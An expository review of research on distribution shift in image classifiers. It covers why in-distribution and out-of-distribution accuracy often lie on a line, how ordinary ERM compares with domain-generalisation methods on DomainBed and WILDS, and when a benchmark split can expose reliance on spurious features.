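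Suppose three classifiers have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and the second and third each correctly classify everything the previous one does, plus another group of images that makes up 10% of the data. If both groups are 1.2 times as common in the new data, each gap in accuracy grows from 10 points to 12, and the three classifiers lie on a line with slope 1.2. If one group grows much more than the other, the gaps grow by different amounts and the classifiers no longer lie on a line.

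The second condition therefore concerns the shift. Any three classifiers can produce eight patterns of right and wrong answers to an image. Six of these, all but "all three right" and "all three wrong", must be roughly as frequent after the shift as before. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, every pattern's new frequency was at most 1.38 times the old one plus 0.8 percentage points, and at least 0.69 times the old one minus 0.5 points. The other two patterns can change freely because they raise or lower all three accuracies together, so accuracy can fall by more than ten points on a shift that is still "small" in this sense.

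Mania and Sra construct examples showing that neither condition is enough alone. In the table, "nested" means that each classifier is correct on every input the weaker ones get right. The last column gives the middle classifier's distance from the line through the other two.

| Mistakes | Size of shift | Old accuracies | New accuracies | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | Large | 60%, 70%, 80% | 50%, 90%, 90% | 20 points |
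| Independent | As for ImageNet-V2 | 60%, 70%, 80% | 64.6%, 57.3%, 82.6% | 16.3 points |
| Nested | As for ImageNet-V2 | 60%, 70%, 80% | Any that the conditions allow | At most 5.5 points |

Real classifiers are only approximately nested. Allowing violations on up to 5% of images raises the limit in the last row to 8.4 points. That limit falls to 4.2 points if the line may pass between the three points instead of through two of them. The real ImageNet models all lie within 4.4 points of the best straight line in plain percentages, and within 1 point of the best probit line.

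The explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, where a pattern's frequency can rise to as much as 2.7 times its original value plus 2 percentage points. Mania and Sra concede that these values give a poor guarantee, but note that only patterns that were originally rare need the large factor and that their argument still holds with some violations. Still, the guarantee is weak for a pair of test sets where the measured line is almost perfect.

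This account also rules out a strong reversal. Suppose the stronger of two classifiers owes its lead to detecting chest tubes, and the new hospital's patients have none. Cases the weaker classifier gets right and the stronger one gets wrong would go from rare to common, which would violate the second condition. With perfectly nested classifiers and a shift as large as ImageNet-V2's, the weaker classifier can overtake the stronger by at most 1.6 points.

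Related theory also restricts the kind of shift. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) studies models that train only the last layer on top of fixed random features. According to *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022), the 2021 paper established an exact linear relation between ID and OOD squared error as the dimension grows. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its label doesn't, so the result doesn't cover a tube that means something different at another hospital. *Monotonic Risk Relationships* extends this kind of analysis to a broader class of linear models and to classification errors.

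### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the correlation can become negative through a combination of label noise (wrong labels in the training data) and nuisance features (features irrelevant to the task).

A model that fits its training data perfectly must also fit the wrong labels. The useful features predict the correct labels, so the model fits the wrong ones by putting weight on nuisance features that happen to distinguish the mislabelled examples. These weights do little harm on the training distribution, but they make the model vulnerable if the nuisance features shift. At the same error rate, a larger training set contains more wrong labels, so the model may use more nuisance features even as its ID accuracy improves.

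Their theorem concerns a linear classifier and a shift that changes only the nuisance features. It has three conditions:

- The classifier's nonzero weights on nuisance features all have sizes between τ and *M*.
- On average the shift pushes against those weights, by at least an amount *g* per unit of weight.
- No positive prediction has a score *c* above τ*gk*, where *k* is the number of nuisance features in use and the score is the weighted sum that the classifier compares with zero.

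If *c* is the largest positive score and *s* measures the random variation of the shift in each coordinate, the shift turns any given positive prediction negative with probability at least

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau g - c/k)^2}{2 s^2 M^2}\right)$$

For example, suppose a classifier uses 50 nuisance features with weights of size 0.1, and the shift moves each feature by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score. Each change has a small effect, but together they lower scores by an average of 50 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 1.25. If no score exceeds 1 and the shift varies little from example to example, practically every positive prediction turns negative. With 100 features, the drop would be 2.5. This shift lowers all scores, so negative predictions stay negative, but Sanyal and colleagues extend the result to mixtures of shifts that push in both directions.

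They illustrated this with 300 features, only one of them useful, and 20% of the training labels flipped. With more training data, ID accuracy rose and OOD accuracy fell, so the correlation was negative, but with clean labels both rose. However, they built the shift from the trained classifier by moving the nuisance features against the signs of its weights, much like the targeted shift that breaks the Gaussian model's line. Each classifier was therefore tested on its own shifted distribution, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same test set. When they turned the shift away from the most harmful direction, the correlation stayed negative up to an angle of about 45 degrees and then gradually became positive.

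The image experiments don't have this problem. In the first, networks classified handwritten digits as below five or not, and the digits' colours correlated with the labels in the training data but less strongly in the test data. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly. ID and OOD accuracy rose together at low levels of label noise and moved in opposite directions at higher ones.

The second experiment used satellite images with five labels. Sanyal and colleagues selected the training data so that 90% of the images followed a fixed pairing of world region and label, then tested about 400 fine-tuned networks on the ordinary WILDS test set. They applied label noise with probability 0.5.

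| Region–label pairing in training | Label noise | Perfect fit to training labels | ID–OOD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Positive |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Yes | Yes | No | Positive, but weaker |
| No | Yes | Not specified | Almost zero |

A strong spurious correlation in the training data was therefore not enough to turn the line negative here. This result doesn't show that such correlations are harmless in general, because the ordinary test set lacks the artificial pairing but doesn't reverse it. The noise level was also extreme, and the negative trend disappeared when early stopping, stronger regularisation or narrower networks prevented a perfect fit. The experiments show that label noise can reverse the line on a real image dataset, but not how often it does so at ordinary noise levels.

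### Facts without an explanation

None of these accounts lets us predict from two datasets alone whether a line will appear. Miller and colleagues say this about both their own model and the earlier ones. They want a theory to explain why CIFAR-10 models stay on a tight line under artificial fog but scatter under Gaussian noise. The covariance result accounts for the scatter under noise, but nobody has shown that fog, or a switch to another image source, preserves the covariance in the way the model requires. Mania and Sra's conditions can be measured only by running the models on labelled data from both distributions, which already provides the accuracies needed to check for a line directly.

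It's also unclear why different classifiers make such similar mistakes. Mania and Sra ask whether the cause is the training data, the types of model or something else, but don't answer the question. Any explanation would have to cover nearest-neighbour methods as well as deep networks, since Miller and colleagues found both on the same lines.

The scatter on Camelyon17 is also unexplained. Early stopping tightened the trend there, and it preserved a positive trend on Sanyal and colleagues' noisy satellite data. The two results may be related, but neither team tested whether fitting wrong labels causes the scatter on Camelyon17.

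Some recent work extends the regularity to language models. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) compares models' losses on their training distribution with their losses on other data, and *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that one form of curve generally fits across architectures and training settings:

$$L_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{test}} = K\,(L_{\text{train}} - E_{\text{train}})^{\kappa}$$

Each *E* is the estimated loss that would remain no matter how much computation went into training, while *K* and κ set the slope and the bend. A κ of 1 gives a straight line. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* found many nearly straight curves for ordinary held-out text and more strongly bent ones for multiple-choice questions. These curves are fitted to data, so they don't explain why the relation takes this form.

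*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies a shift in which the link between an example's source and its label changes. Across five training runs that differed only in random seed, ID worst-group accuracy didn't strongly predict OOD worst-group accuracy, though five such runs are too few to establish that no line exists. When the experimenters held a model fixed and varied the strength of the link in the test data, its worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with the logarithm of that strength, so its OOD score depended heavily on the strength chosen for the test.

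## How ordinary training came to match the specialised methods

Until 2020, papers on domain generalisation differed in their datasets, networks and methods for setting hyperparameters, the choices fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a decade of this work and found that some papers didn't explain how their hyperparameters were chosen. The researchers may have used the test data to choose them. To compare the methods fairly, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran them under one set of rules.

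### One protocol for every method

The first version of their study compared nine methods, counting ERM, and took 45,900 trained networks. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2021 compared fourteen and took 58,000. With sketches as the PACS test domain, for example, the procedure for one method is:

1. Split each domain at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).
2. Draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and train a network with each on the large parts of the photographs, art paintings and cartoons.
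3. Pick one of the 20 with a fixed selection rule.
4. Report its accuracy on the large part of the sketches.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did this for every test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new splits, hyperparameters and initial weights, because a method can look good just from a lucky random search.

Step 3 is difficult because the developer isn't supposed to have any data from the test domain. The study compares three rules:

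- **Training-domain validation** picks the network with the highest accuracy on the small parts of the training domains. It assumes that the test domain resembles them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains each combination several times, each time without one of the training domains, and scores it on the missing one. The combination with the best average is then retrained on all of them. This assumes that the training and test domains are draws from one population of domains.
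- **Test-domain validation**, also called the oracle, picks the network with the highest accuracy on the small part of the test domain. It may look only at the final state of each network.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use the oracle to estimate how much poor selection reduces accuracy. They don't accept it as a valid way to benchmark, since a developer with labelled sketches could train on them. They also argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, because choosing a rule means assuming something about how the test domain relates to the training domains.

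### Which methods beat ERM

This table gives ERM's average accuracy over the seven datasets in the 2021 version, and each other method's difference from it in percentage points.

| Method | Main idea | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Minimise average loss | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | Match feature means and covariances | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| SagNet | Keep image content, randomise style | +0.6 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
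| Mixup | Train on blends of images from different domains | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| MLDG | Learn across domains by meta-learning | +0.1 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| MTL | Give the classifier a summary of the domain | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| DANN | Match features with an adversarial network | −0.5 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| RSC | Discard the most active features in training | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| ARM | MTL with a separate network for the summary | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
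| C-DANN | DANN applied within each class | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| V-REx | Penalise unequal losses across domains | −1.0 | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| IRM | Same best classifier in every domain | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Group DRO | More weight on domains with high loss | −1.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| MMD | Match feature distributions by another distance | −3.3 | −2.5 | −1.8 |

ERM ranks fifth of fourteen methods under training-domain validation, seventh under leave-one-domain-out validation, and joint third under oracle selection, so it is too strong to say that it wins. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any of these rules, but in their table CORAL leads it by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation.

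They also report that no improvement over ERM is statistically significant. That seems right for most of the averages, but it understates CORAL's advantage. Under training-domain validation, CORAL equals or beats ERM on all seven datasets. On Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, it scores 68.7% against 66.5%, each with a standard error of 0.3. They recommend using either ERM or CORAL.

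The methods at the other end of the table fall behind ERM largely because of one dataset, DomainNet. It has 345 classes and 586,575 images, far more than the other datasets. Under training-domain validation, IRM scores 33.9% on DomainNet and ERM scores 40.9%. Without DomainNet, IRM's average is within about a quarter of a point of ERM's.

Small gaps in the ranking also aren't stable between versions of the study. In the first version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had MMD 0.9 points ahead of ERM under leave-one-domain-out, but in the second it was 2.5 points behind. IRM went from 0.3 points ahead of ERM under the oracle to 1.8 behind. The safe reading is that none of the methods has a large, general advantage over ERM on these datasets, and several do worse.

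### Why the baseline was so strong

Across four datasets, ERM averaged 81.9%, only 0.3 points above the average of the best published result for each (81.6%). On PACS it scored 85.5%, below RSC's published 87.8%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC under the same procedure as ERM, it scored 85.2%, which erased its lead. Their implementation may have been weaker than the original, or the original may have had more favourable conditions.

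Much of the earlier work had used ResNet-18, a smaller network than the ResNet-50 in DomainBed. To measure how much the larger network and data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes applied to the training images) contributed, the study trained ERM with and without each. The last column averages the five datasets that aren't built from handwritten digits.

| ERM with | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Mean of five |
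|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 35.0 | 57.4 |
| ResNet-18, augmentation | 79.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 58.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.2 | 67.7 | 41.5 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-50, augmentation | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 63.3 |

Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 adds about five points, several times as much as CORAL adds to ERM. A new method tested on ResNet-50 could easily beat an old ERM score from ResNet-18 without doing anything about distribution shift.

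Augmentation raises average accuracy by less than one point, and most of the gain comes from Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations. It lowers accuracy on Office-Home. This comparison probably understates the value of augmentation, because both networks had learned from augmented images during pretraining on ImageNet.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of careful tuning in the same way. It does show how much the selection rule matters for ERM:

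| ERM on | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 41.4 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.3 |

The two selection rules that a developer could use in practice give averages that differ by 3.4 points. Almost any method chosen by the better rule would therefore look like an improvement over an ERM baseline chosen by the worse one.

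Leave-one-domain-out does worse, which is a little surprising because it imitates the real task more closely. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tried to improve on training-domain validation by combining the two methods. His rule takes the 16 best of 64 configurations by training-domain accuracy, then picks the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out score after a deduction for variation between domains. He developed it on two datasets and tested it unchanged on two others, with 14 test domains in all. The gain was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0, and the new rule did worse on nine of the 14 domains. The experiment used short training runs on a ResNet-18, so it isn't a repeat of DomainBed, but it gives no sign that training-domain validation was holding methods back on ordinary image datasets.

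### What the line adds

Accuracy on the line would explain why the simple rule works, since the network with the best ID accuracy would then be a good choice for the new domain too. In the table above, the oracle, which uses the test domain to choose the network, improves ERM by less than half a point on VLCS and DomainNet and not at all on Office-Home or Rotated MNIST.

On Terra Incognita, however, the oracle adds 6.9 points. This is consistent with the looser correlation that Miller and colleagues found on wildlife photographs from a different collection. But the DomainBed tables list only OOD accuracy, so they can't be used to check whether the correlation is also looser on Terra Incognita.

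The line also puts methods that add a penalty at a disadvantage. The CIFAR-10 classifiers discussed earlier all lost about 0.45 on the probit scale. On such a line, a network with 95% ID accuracy has about 88.4% OOD accuracy. If a penalty lowers its ID accuracy to 93%, its expected OOD accuracy falls to about 84.8%. The penalty would then have to raise OOD accuracy about 3.6 points above the line to match the network trained without it. ERM has no penalty to lower its ID accuracy, and anything that improves it on familiar data, like a better network, should help on unfamiliar data too.

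*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, where the penalty is so strong relative to the classification loss that the network learns nothing useful even on the training domains. Most of the penalties selected in practice are milder. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute much of the near-tie to hyperparameter settings under which the specialised methods behave like ERM. Selecting settings by ID accuracy will tend to favour those.

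### Colored MNIST

One dataset in the suite breaks this pattern on purpose. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from handwritten digits so that colour would predict the label better than shape in training and then mislead the model in the test. Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, set out the construction in four steps:

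1. Give digits 0–4 the preliminary label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, but flip the code with probability *p*.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The value of *p* is 0.1 in one training domain and 0.2 in the other, so colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time, respectively. In the test domain *p* is 0.9, so colour agrees only 10% of the time.

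Because of the label noise, a model that recognises every digit perfectly gets 75% accuracy in every domain. A model that uses only colour gets 85% on the pooled training domains. Combining the two doesn't help, because when they disagree the colour is more likely to be right. The best possible ID predictor therefore uses colour alone, and it gets 10% on the test domain.

Training-domain validation then has to choose between a network that uses colour and scores about 85%, and a network that uses shape and scores at most 75%. It takes the first, whichever method produced them. These are the accuracies on the reversed domain in DomainBed:

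| Method | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 10.0 | 28.7 |
| CORAL | 9.9 | 10.2 | 31.1 |
| Group DRO | 10.0 | 10.2 | 36.8 |
| MMD | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50.6 |
| V-REx | 10.2 | 10.1 | 55.2 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 23.1 | 58.5 |

Under training-domain validation, all the methods score 10%. With the oracle, IRM is 30 points ahead of ERM. Some of the 20 IRM networks had largely stopped relying on colour, but training-domain validation discarded them. Wang and colleagues write that no method beats random guessing under any of the three rules, but the last column contradicts this. IRM still falls far short of 75%, and MMD's 50.6% may just be guessing.

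DomainBed also tests on the other two domains, where ERM gets 71.7% and 72.9%. In both cases the training data include the reversed domain, so the correlations between colour and label almost cancel out and ERM learns shape. The published average of these two results and the 10.0% is 51.5%, which looks like chance even though ERM's accuracy is far from 50% on all three domains.

With leave-one-domain-out selection, when the 90% domain is the test domain, networks are trained on either the 80% domain or the reversed one and validated on the other. A network that learns colour scores far below 50% in validation, so this rule can also go wrong, by selecting a network that has learned nothing. That is probably why ERM's accuracy on the 90% domain is exactly 50.0% under this rule.

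Wang and colleagues blame a shortage of training domains instead. They prove that, in the worst case, any method needs on the order of 1/ε² domains to get within ε of the best possible error, however many examples each domain has. They also trained on versions of Colored MNIST with more domains, drawing *p* at random between 0 and 1, and tested on data where colour carries no information. ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with four domains to 74.4% with 192, close to the 75% ceiling, while IRM's rose from 55.0% to 72.9%.

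More domains clearly helped, but the design makes the task easy for ERM. If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, colour is useless on average, so ERM gains nothing by learning it from the pooled data. The specialised methods did not pull ahead as the number of domains grew. ERM also keeps up with them on the wildlife data in WILDS, which come from 323 cameras.

### WILDS and the missing advantage

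WILDS is a partly independent check on DomainBed, and ERM remained competitive there too. Koh and colleagues found only one large gain over ERM, from Group DRO on the online comments. Performance on that dataset is measured by worst-group accuracy, which is close to what Group DRO is designed to improve.

Galstyan and colleagues used the lymph-node images in WILDS to find a reason why methods that match features across domains may not help. When such a method succeeded in making the hospitals' features more alike, including those of the unseen hospital, the features also became less useful for classifying the unseen hospital's images.

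In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) asked why the specialised methods' theoretical advantage does not appear on standard benchmarks. They start from label noise and consider a linear classifier with enough irrelevant features to memorise any example that its useful features get wrong. In their setup, a fraction η of the *n* training labels is flipped, and a spurious feature agrees with the true label in a fraction γ of examples.

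A classifier based on core features has to memorise the flipped examples, of which there are η*n*. A classifier based on the spurious feature has to memorise every example where that feature disagrees with the recorded label. The difference between the two counts is

$$n\,(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, a model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise ten additional examples if the labels are clean, but only five if a quarter of them are flipped. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising examples requires larger weights. By the theorem, the spurious solution is therefore the smaller one if using a simpler feature reduces the weights by more than memorising the additional examples increases them. Label noise makes this more likely, and a larger training set makes it less likely.

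IRM's penalty makes it hard for a model to memorise a wrong label. For a single example, IRM's gradient equals ERM's gradient multiplied by a factor that turns negative once the prediction is confident enough. Past that point, training lowers the confidence. V-REx has a similar property. ERM and Mixup don't, and Group DRO only slows memorisation for a while.

On Colored MNIST, the experiments matched the theory. With almost no label noise, shape predicts the label better than colour does, and ERM did as well as the other methods. As the noise rose towards 25%, IRM and V-REx did clearly better than ERM.

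The advantage disappeared on real images. Qiao and Low added 10% and 25% label noise to four DomainBed datasets and used data from the test domain to select networks. IRM scored below ERM in all eight comparisons. V-REx beat ERM once, by 0.4 points. Mixup matched or beat ERM every time, although it has no special resistance to noise.

They offer several explanations:

- Pretrained networks need less training, which leaves less time to memorise wrong labels.
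- The spurious feature may be harder to learn than the core one. In a collection of celebrity portraits, hair colour is the label and gender the spurious feature, and gender may be the harder of the two to detect.
- IRM needs training domains in which the spurious correlation differs. The difference is ten percentage points in Colored MNIST but less than two in the versions of Waterbirds and the portraits that they built to resemble it.
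- Each domain may have its own spurious features, and learning all of them could be harder than learning the core features.

From this they conjecture that ERM's reliance on spurious features is less of a problem in practice than theory suggests. The results fit this conjecture, but they would look the same if relying on spurious features never lowered accuracy on these test sets.

In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, ERM got only 60.0% on the worst group, far behind Group DRO. Qiao and Low let every method, including ERM, use the group labels, and chose networks by worst-group accuracy on validation data. ERM then reached 86.7%. Much of Group DRO's original lead therefore probably came from its access to group labels rather than from its training method.

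### Were the specialised methods undertuned?

DomainBed gives each method 20 random trials, which tunes methods with more settings less thoroughly. For ERM, the trials vary the learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. DANN has at least eight more settings, so 20 trials cover its possible combinations much more thinly. IRM's penalty ranges from 0.1 to 100,000. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original Colored MNIST experiment used a value of about 91,257, found with 50 trials. Only about three of DomainBed's 20 draws would fall between 10,000 and 100,000, and each would also need a suitable learning rate and a suitable moment to switch the penalty on.

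The DomainNet scores support this complaint. If a method can behave almost like ERM at some settings, a thorough search shouldn't leave it seven points behind. MMD scored 23.4% there with a standard error of 9.5, which suggests that at least one of the three repetitions went badly wrong.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked whether 20 trials were enough by running 100 on PACS. Under training-domain validation, accuracy went from 85.5% to 85.2%. But they ran this check only for ERM, which has the fewest settings to tune, so it doesn't show whether 20 trials were enough for the other methods.

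Qiao and Low partly answer this. Selecting on the test domain should pick out the best IRM network from the search, yet IRM still trailed ERM on all four datasets. But they used the same 20 trials, and they concede that their search may be far from complete, since Group DRO can reproducibly score much higher than it did in their experiments. They add that a broader search might also improve ERM.

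Undertuning probably explains some of the worst scores, but there is little evidence that it hides a large general advantage for the specialised methods. A better test would give more tuning trials to methods with more settings, and neither study did that.

### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers tune less. *Moment Alignment* (2025) tries five combinations of hyperparameters instead of 20. It acknowledges that the methods may not reach their full potential, but calls the comparison fair because all of them have the same limit. An equal limit doesn't make the comparison fair if some methods need more trials than others. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) fixes the learning rate and doesn't tune dropout or weight decay, but does search over the penalties of its own method. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) chooses one setting on PACS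 and uses it on every dataset, because extensive tuning can bias a benchmark.

The selection rule is also still in dispute. *Moment Alignment* puts oracle results in its main text, arguing that nobody would deploy a model without checking it on at least a little target-domain data. This describes practice reasonably well, but oracle selection changes the problem, so those scores can't be compared with those from training-domain validation. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) keeps the original setup of ResNet-50 and training-domain validation.

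Papers on newer methods do report larger gains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists PACS scores of 83.8% for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL, 81.1% for IRM, and between 85.2% and 87.3% for several later methods. Part of that lead depends on the baseline, because ERM scored 85.5% in DomainBed. The paper's own method scores 86.0%, which is 2.2 points above its ERM figure and half a point above DomainBed's. Changing the network alone moved ERM by more than six points on PACS, so these gains count as progress on distribution shift only if every method used the same network.

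*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a method that beats ERM on DomainBed averages, but warns that averages alone can mislead. In the 2026 PACS table, for example, the method DynMoE is 1.4 points ahead of ERM on average but 5.4 points behind on sketches, the domain least like a photograph.

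## When a test can expose reliance on spurious features

ERM can top a leaderboard either because its models depend little on spurious features or because they depend on them heavily and those features still help in the test. In their paper on misspecified benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the second case is common. In that case, a method that removes spurious correlations would have no advantage over ERM on the test.

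### Two predictors on one split

The argument compares two predictors. The all-feature predictor is the best one on the training distribution, and it uses every feature that helps there. The core-only predictor is the best one that uses core features alone. A split is well-specified if the all-feature predictor does worse OOD than the core-only predictor, and misspecified otherwise. "Misspecified" applies only to testing reliance on spurious features, so a misspecified split may still be a good test of whether a model copes with a new tissue stain or a darker forest.

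An invented example shows what the definition requires. Half the patients have the label *y* = +1 and half have *y* = −1. The core feature equals *y* plus standard normal noise at every hospital. The spurious feature has an average of *ry* instead of *y*, with separate noise of the same size:

$$x_{\text{core}} = y + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_{\text{sp}} = r\,y + \varepsilon_2$$

At the training hospital *r* is 1, so the two features are equally informative. At the new hospital *r* can be anything. A classifier with weight *a* on the core feature and *b* on the spurious one has these accuracies on the probit scale:

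$$z_{\text{ID}} = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}, \qquad z_{\text{OOD}} = \frac{a+r\,b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

Equal weights give the highest ID accuracy, Φ(√2) = 92.1%. The core-only predictor has *b* = 0 and gets Φ(1) = 84.1% at both hospitals.

| *r* at the new hospital | All-feature, OOD | Core-only, OOD | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 84.1% | Misspecified |
| 0.414 | 84.1% | 84.1% | Break-even |
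| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% | Well-specified |
| −0.5 | 63.8% | 84.1% | Well-specified |
| −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% | Well-specified |

Solving (1 + *r*)/√2 = 1 gives the break-even point, *r* = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. The spurious feature can therefore lose more than half its strength and still be worth using.

A drop in accuracy is thus poor evidence that a split is well-specified. At *r* = 0.7 the all-feature predictor loses 3.6 points, entirely because of the spurious feature, but a model that ignored the feature would do even worse. Koh and colleagues chose the WILDS datasets partly because they show such drops. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes misspecified benchmarks as an ideal setting with no incorrect associations in the training data to harm OOD performance. This description is easy to misread, because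 a misspecified split can contain spurious features that cause a drop in accuracy, as long as a model that ignored them would do worse.

### How much the relation has to change

In the example the two features start out equally strong. Suppose instead that the spurious feature is *k* times as strong as the core feature in training. The break-even value becomes

$$r^* = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

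This threshold is always below one half. It is 0.47 for a spurious feature half as strong as the core one, 0.41 for an equally strong one and 0.24 for one three times as strong. So the stronger a spurious feature is, the more it has to weaken before a test can penalise its use. These values hold for features with independent Gaussian noise, and other data would have other thresholds.

A relation can also become unreliable without its average changing. If the spurious feature still has mean *y* at the new hospital but its noise has standard deviation *v*, the all-feature predictor's OOD probit accuracy is 2/√(1 + *v*²). This falls below the core-only predictor's once *v* exceeds √3 (about 1.73). At *v* = 3, the all-feature predictor's accuracy is 73.6%. The two predictors are equally accurate when added noise reduces the feature's signal-to-noise ratio to 0.58, or when a weaker mean reduces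 it to 0.41. Added noise lowers accuracy more at the same ratio because the model keeps the weight it learned in training, so the noise enters its score in full.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the 2024 workshop paper that preceded the argument about misspecified benchmarks, includes both routes, requiring either a reversal or a sufficient loss of signal-to-noise ratio. In the example, whether a loss is sufficient depends on how strong the features were in training and on how the ratio fell.

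Real data contain many spurious features, and the definition concerns their combined effect. Suppose there are one core feature and four spurious ones, all equally strong in training, where a predictor that uses all five gets 98.7% accuracy. At the new hospital, one spurious feature reverses completely and the other three keep 90% of their strength. The all-feature predictor then gets 88.6%, still above the core-only predictor's 84.1%, so the split is misspecified even though one feature reversed. A model that dropped only the reversed feature would get 96.8%, so a robustness method can still gain eight points on a misspecified split.

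A well-specified split also does not always give the highest score to the model that relies least on spurious features. At *r* = 0.3 in the two-feature example, a model that weights both features equally gets 82.1% OOD accuracy and the core-only predictor gets 84.1%, so the split is well-specified. But a model that gives the spurious feature 0.3 times the weight of the core one gets 85.2%. For any *r* between 0 and 1, the best OOD predictor puts some weight on the spurious feature. *r* must be zero or negative for every increase in that weight, starting from zero, to lower OOD accuracy. A benchmark meant to rank models by how much they rely on a feature should therefore remove or reverse the feature's relation to the label.

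With a full reversal, the best predictor for the new hospital would give the spurious feature a negative weight and reach 92.1% accuracy. A developer can't know this without data from that hospital. The core-only predictor is the cautious choice because its 84.1% is the best accuracy any linear rule can guarantee for every *r* between −1 and 1.

### The training domains count too

Reversing a spurious correlation in the test domain isn't enough to expose reliance on it if the training domains already contain a reversal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows this on Colored MNIST, whose three domains have 90%, 80% and 10% agreement between colour and label. When a domain with 70% agreement was added, the methods' worst-domain accuracy remained far from their median. Adding a domain with a reversed relation,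 written −80%, brought worst-domain accuracy much closer to the median and reduced the standard deviation across domains to single digits.

The definition explains why. When the 10% domain is the test and the training domains are equally large, adding the 70% domain brings colour's average agreement in training to 80%, still above the 75% for shape. The best ID predictor therefore relies on colour and fails the test. If the added domain has 20% agreement instead, colour's average drops to 63%, so the best ID predictor relies on shape and gets 75%, the same as the core-only predictor. The split is then misspecified under the definition, even though the test data is unchanged.

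The extra domain clearly helps a developer, because ordinary training now finds the core feature, but it also removes the difficulty that a researcher comparing methods needs the test to measure. Whether a test is well-specified therefore depends on the split, and one dataset can contain both well-specified and misspecified splits.

The size of a shift doesn't determine whether a test can expose reliance on spurious features either. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) orders its patterns by the size of the shift, on the grounds that larger shifts turn more features spurious. This is reasonable as a general tendency, but spurious features can remain useful under a large shift, and even a small shift can reverse a feature that the models depend on.

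### Why a well-specified split should break the line

To use the definition directly, a researcher would need to know the core features and the best predictor that uses them, but nobody knows these for most photographs. Accuracy on the line offers an indirect test. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, a split that meets their conditions should not show a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, so a split that does show one must fail the conditions.

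The reason is visible in the two predictors. On a well-specified split, the all-feature predictor is at least as accurate as the core-only predictor ID and less accurate OOD. If both appear in the plot and their ID accuracies differ, the line between them slopes down. Suppose that every model, including these two, lies within a vertical distance ε of a rising line with slope *m*, and that Δ is the gap between the two predictors' ID accuracies on the probit scale. Then

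$$z_{\text{OOD}}(\text{all-feature}) - z_{\text{OOD}}(\text{core-only}) \;\ge\; m\Delta - 2\varepsilon$$

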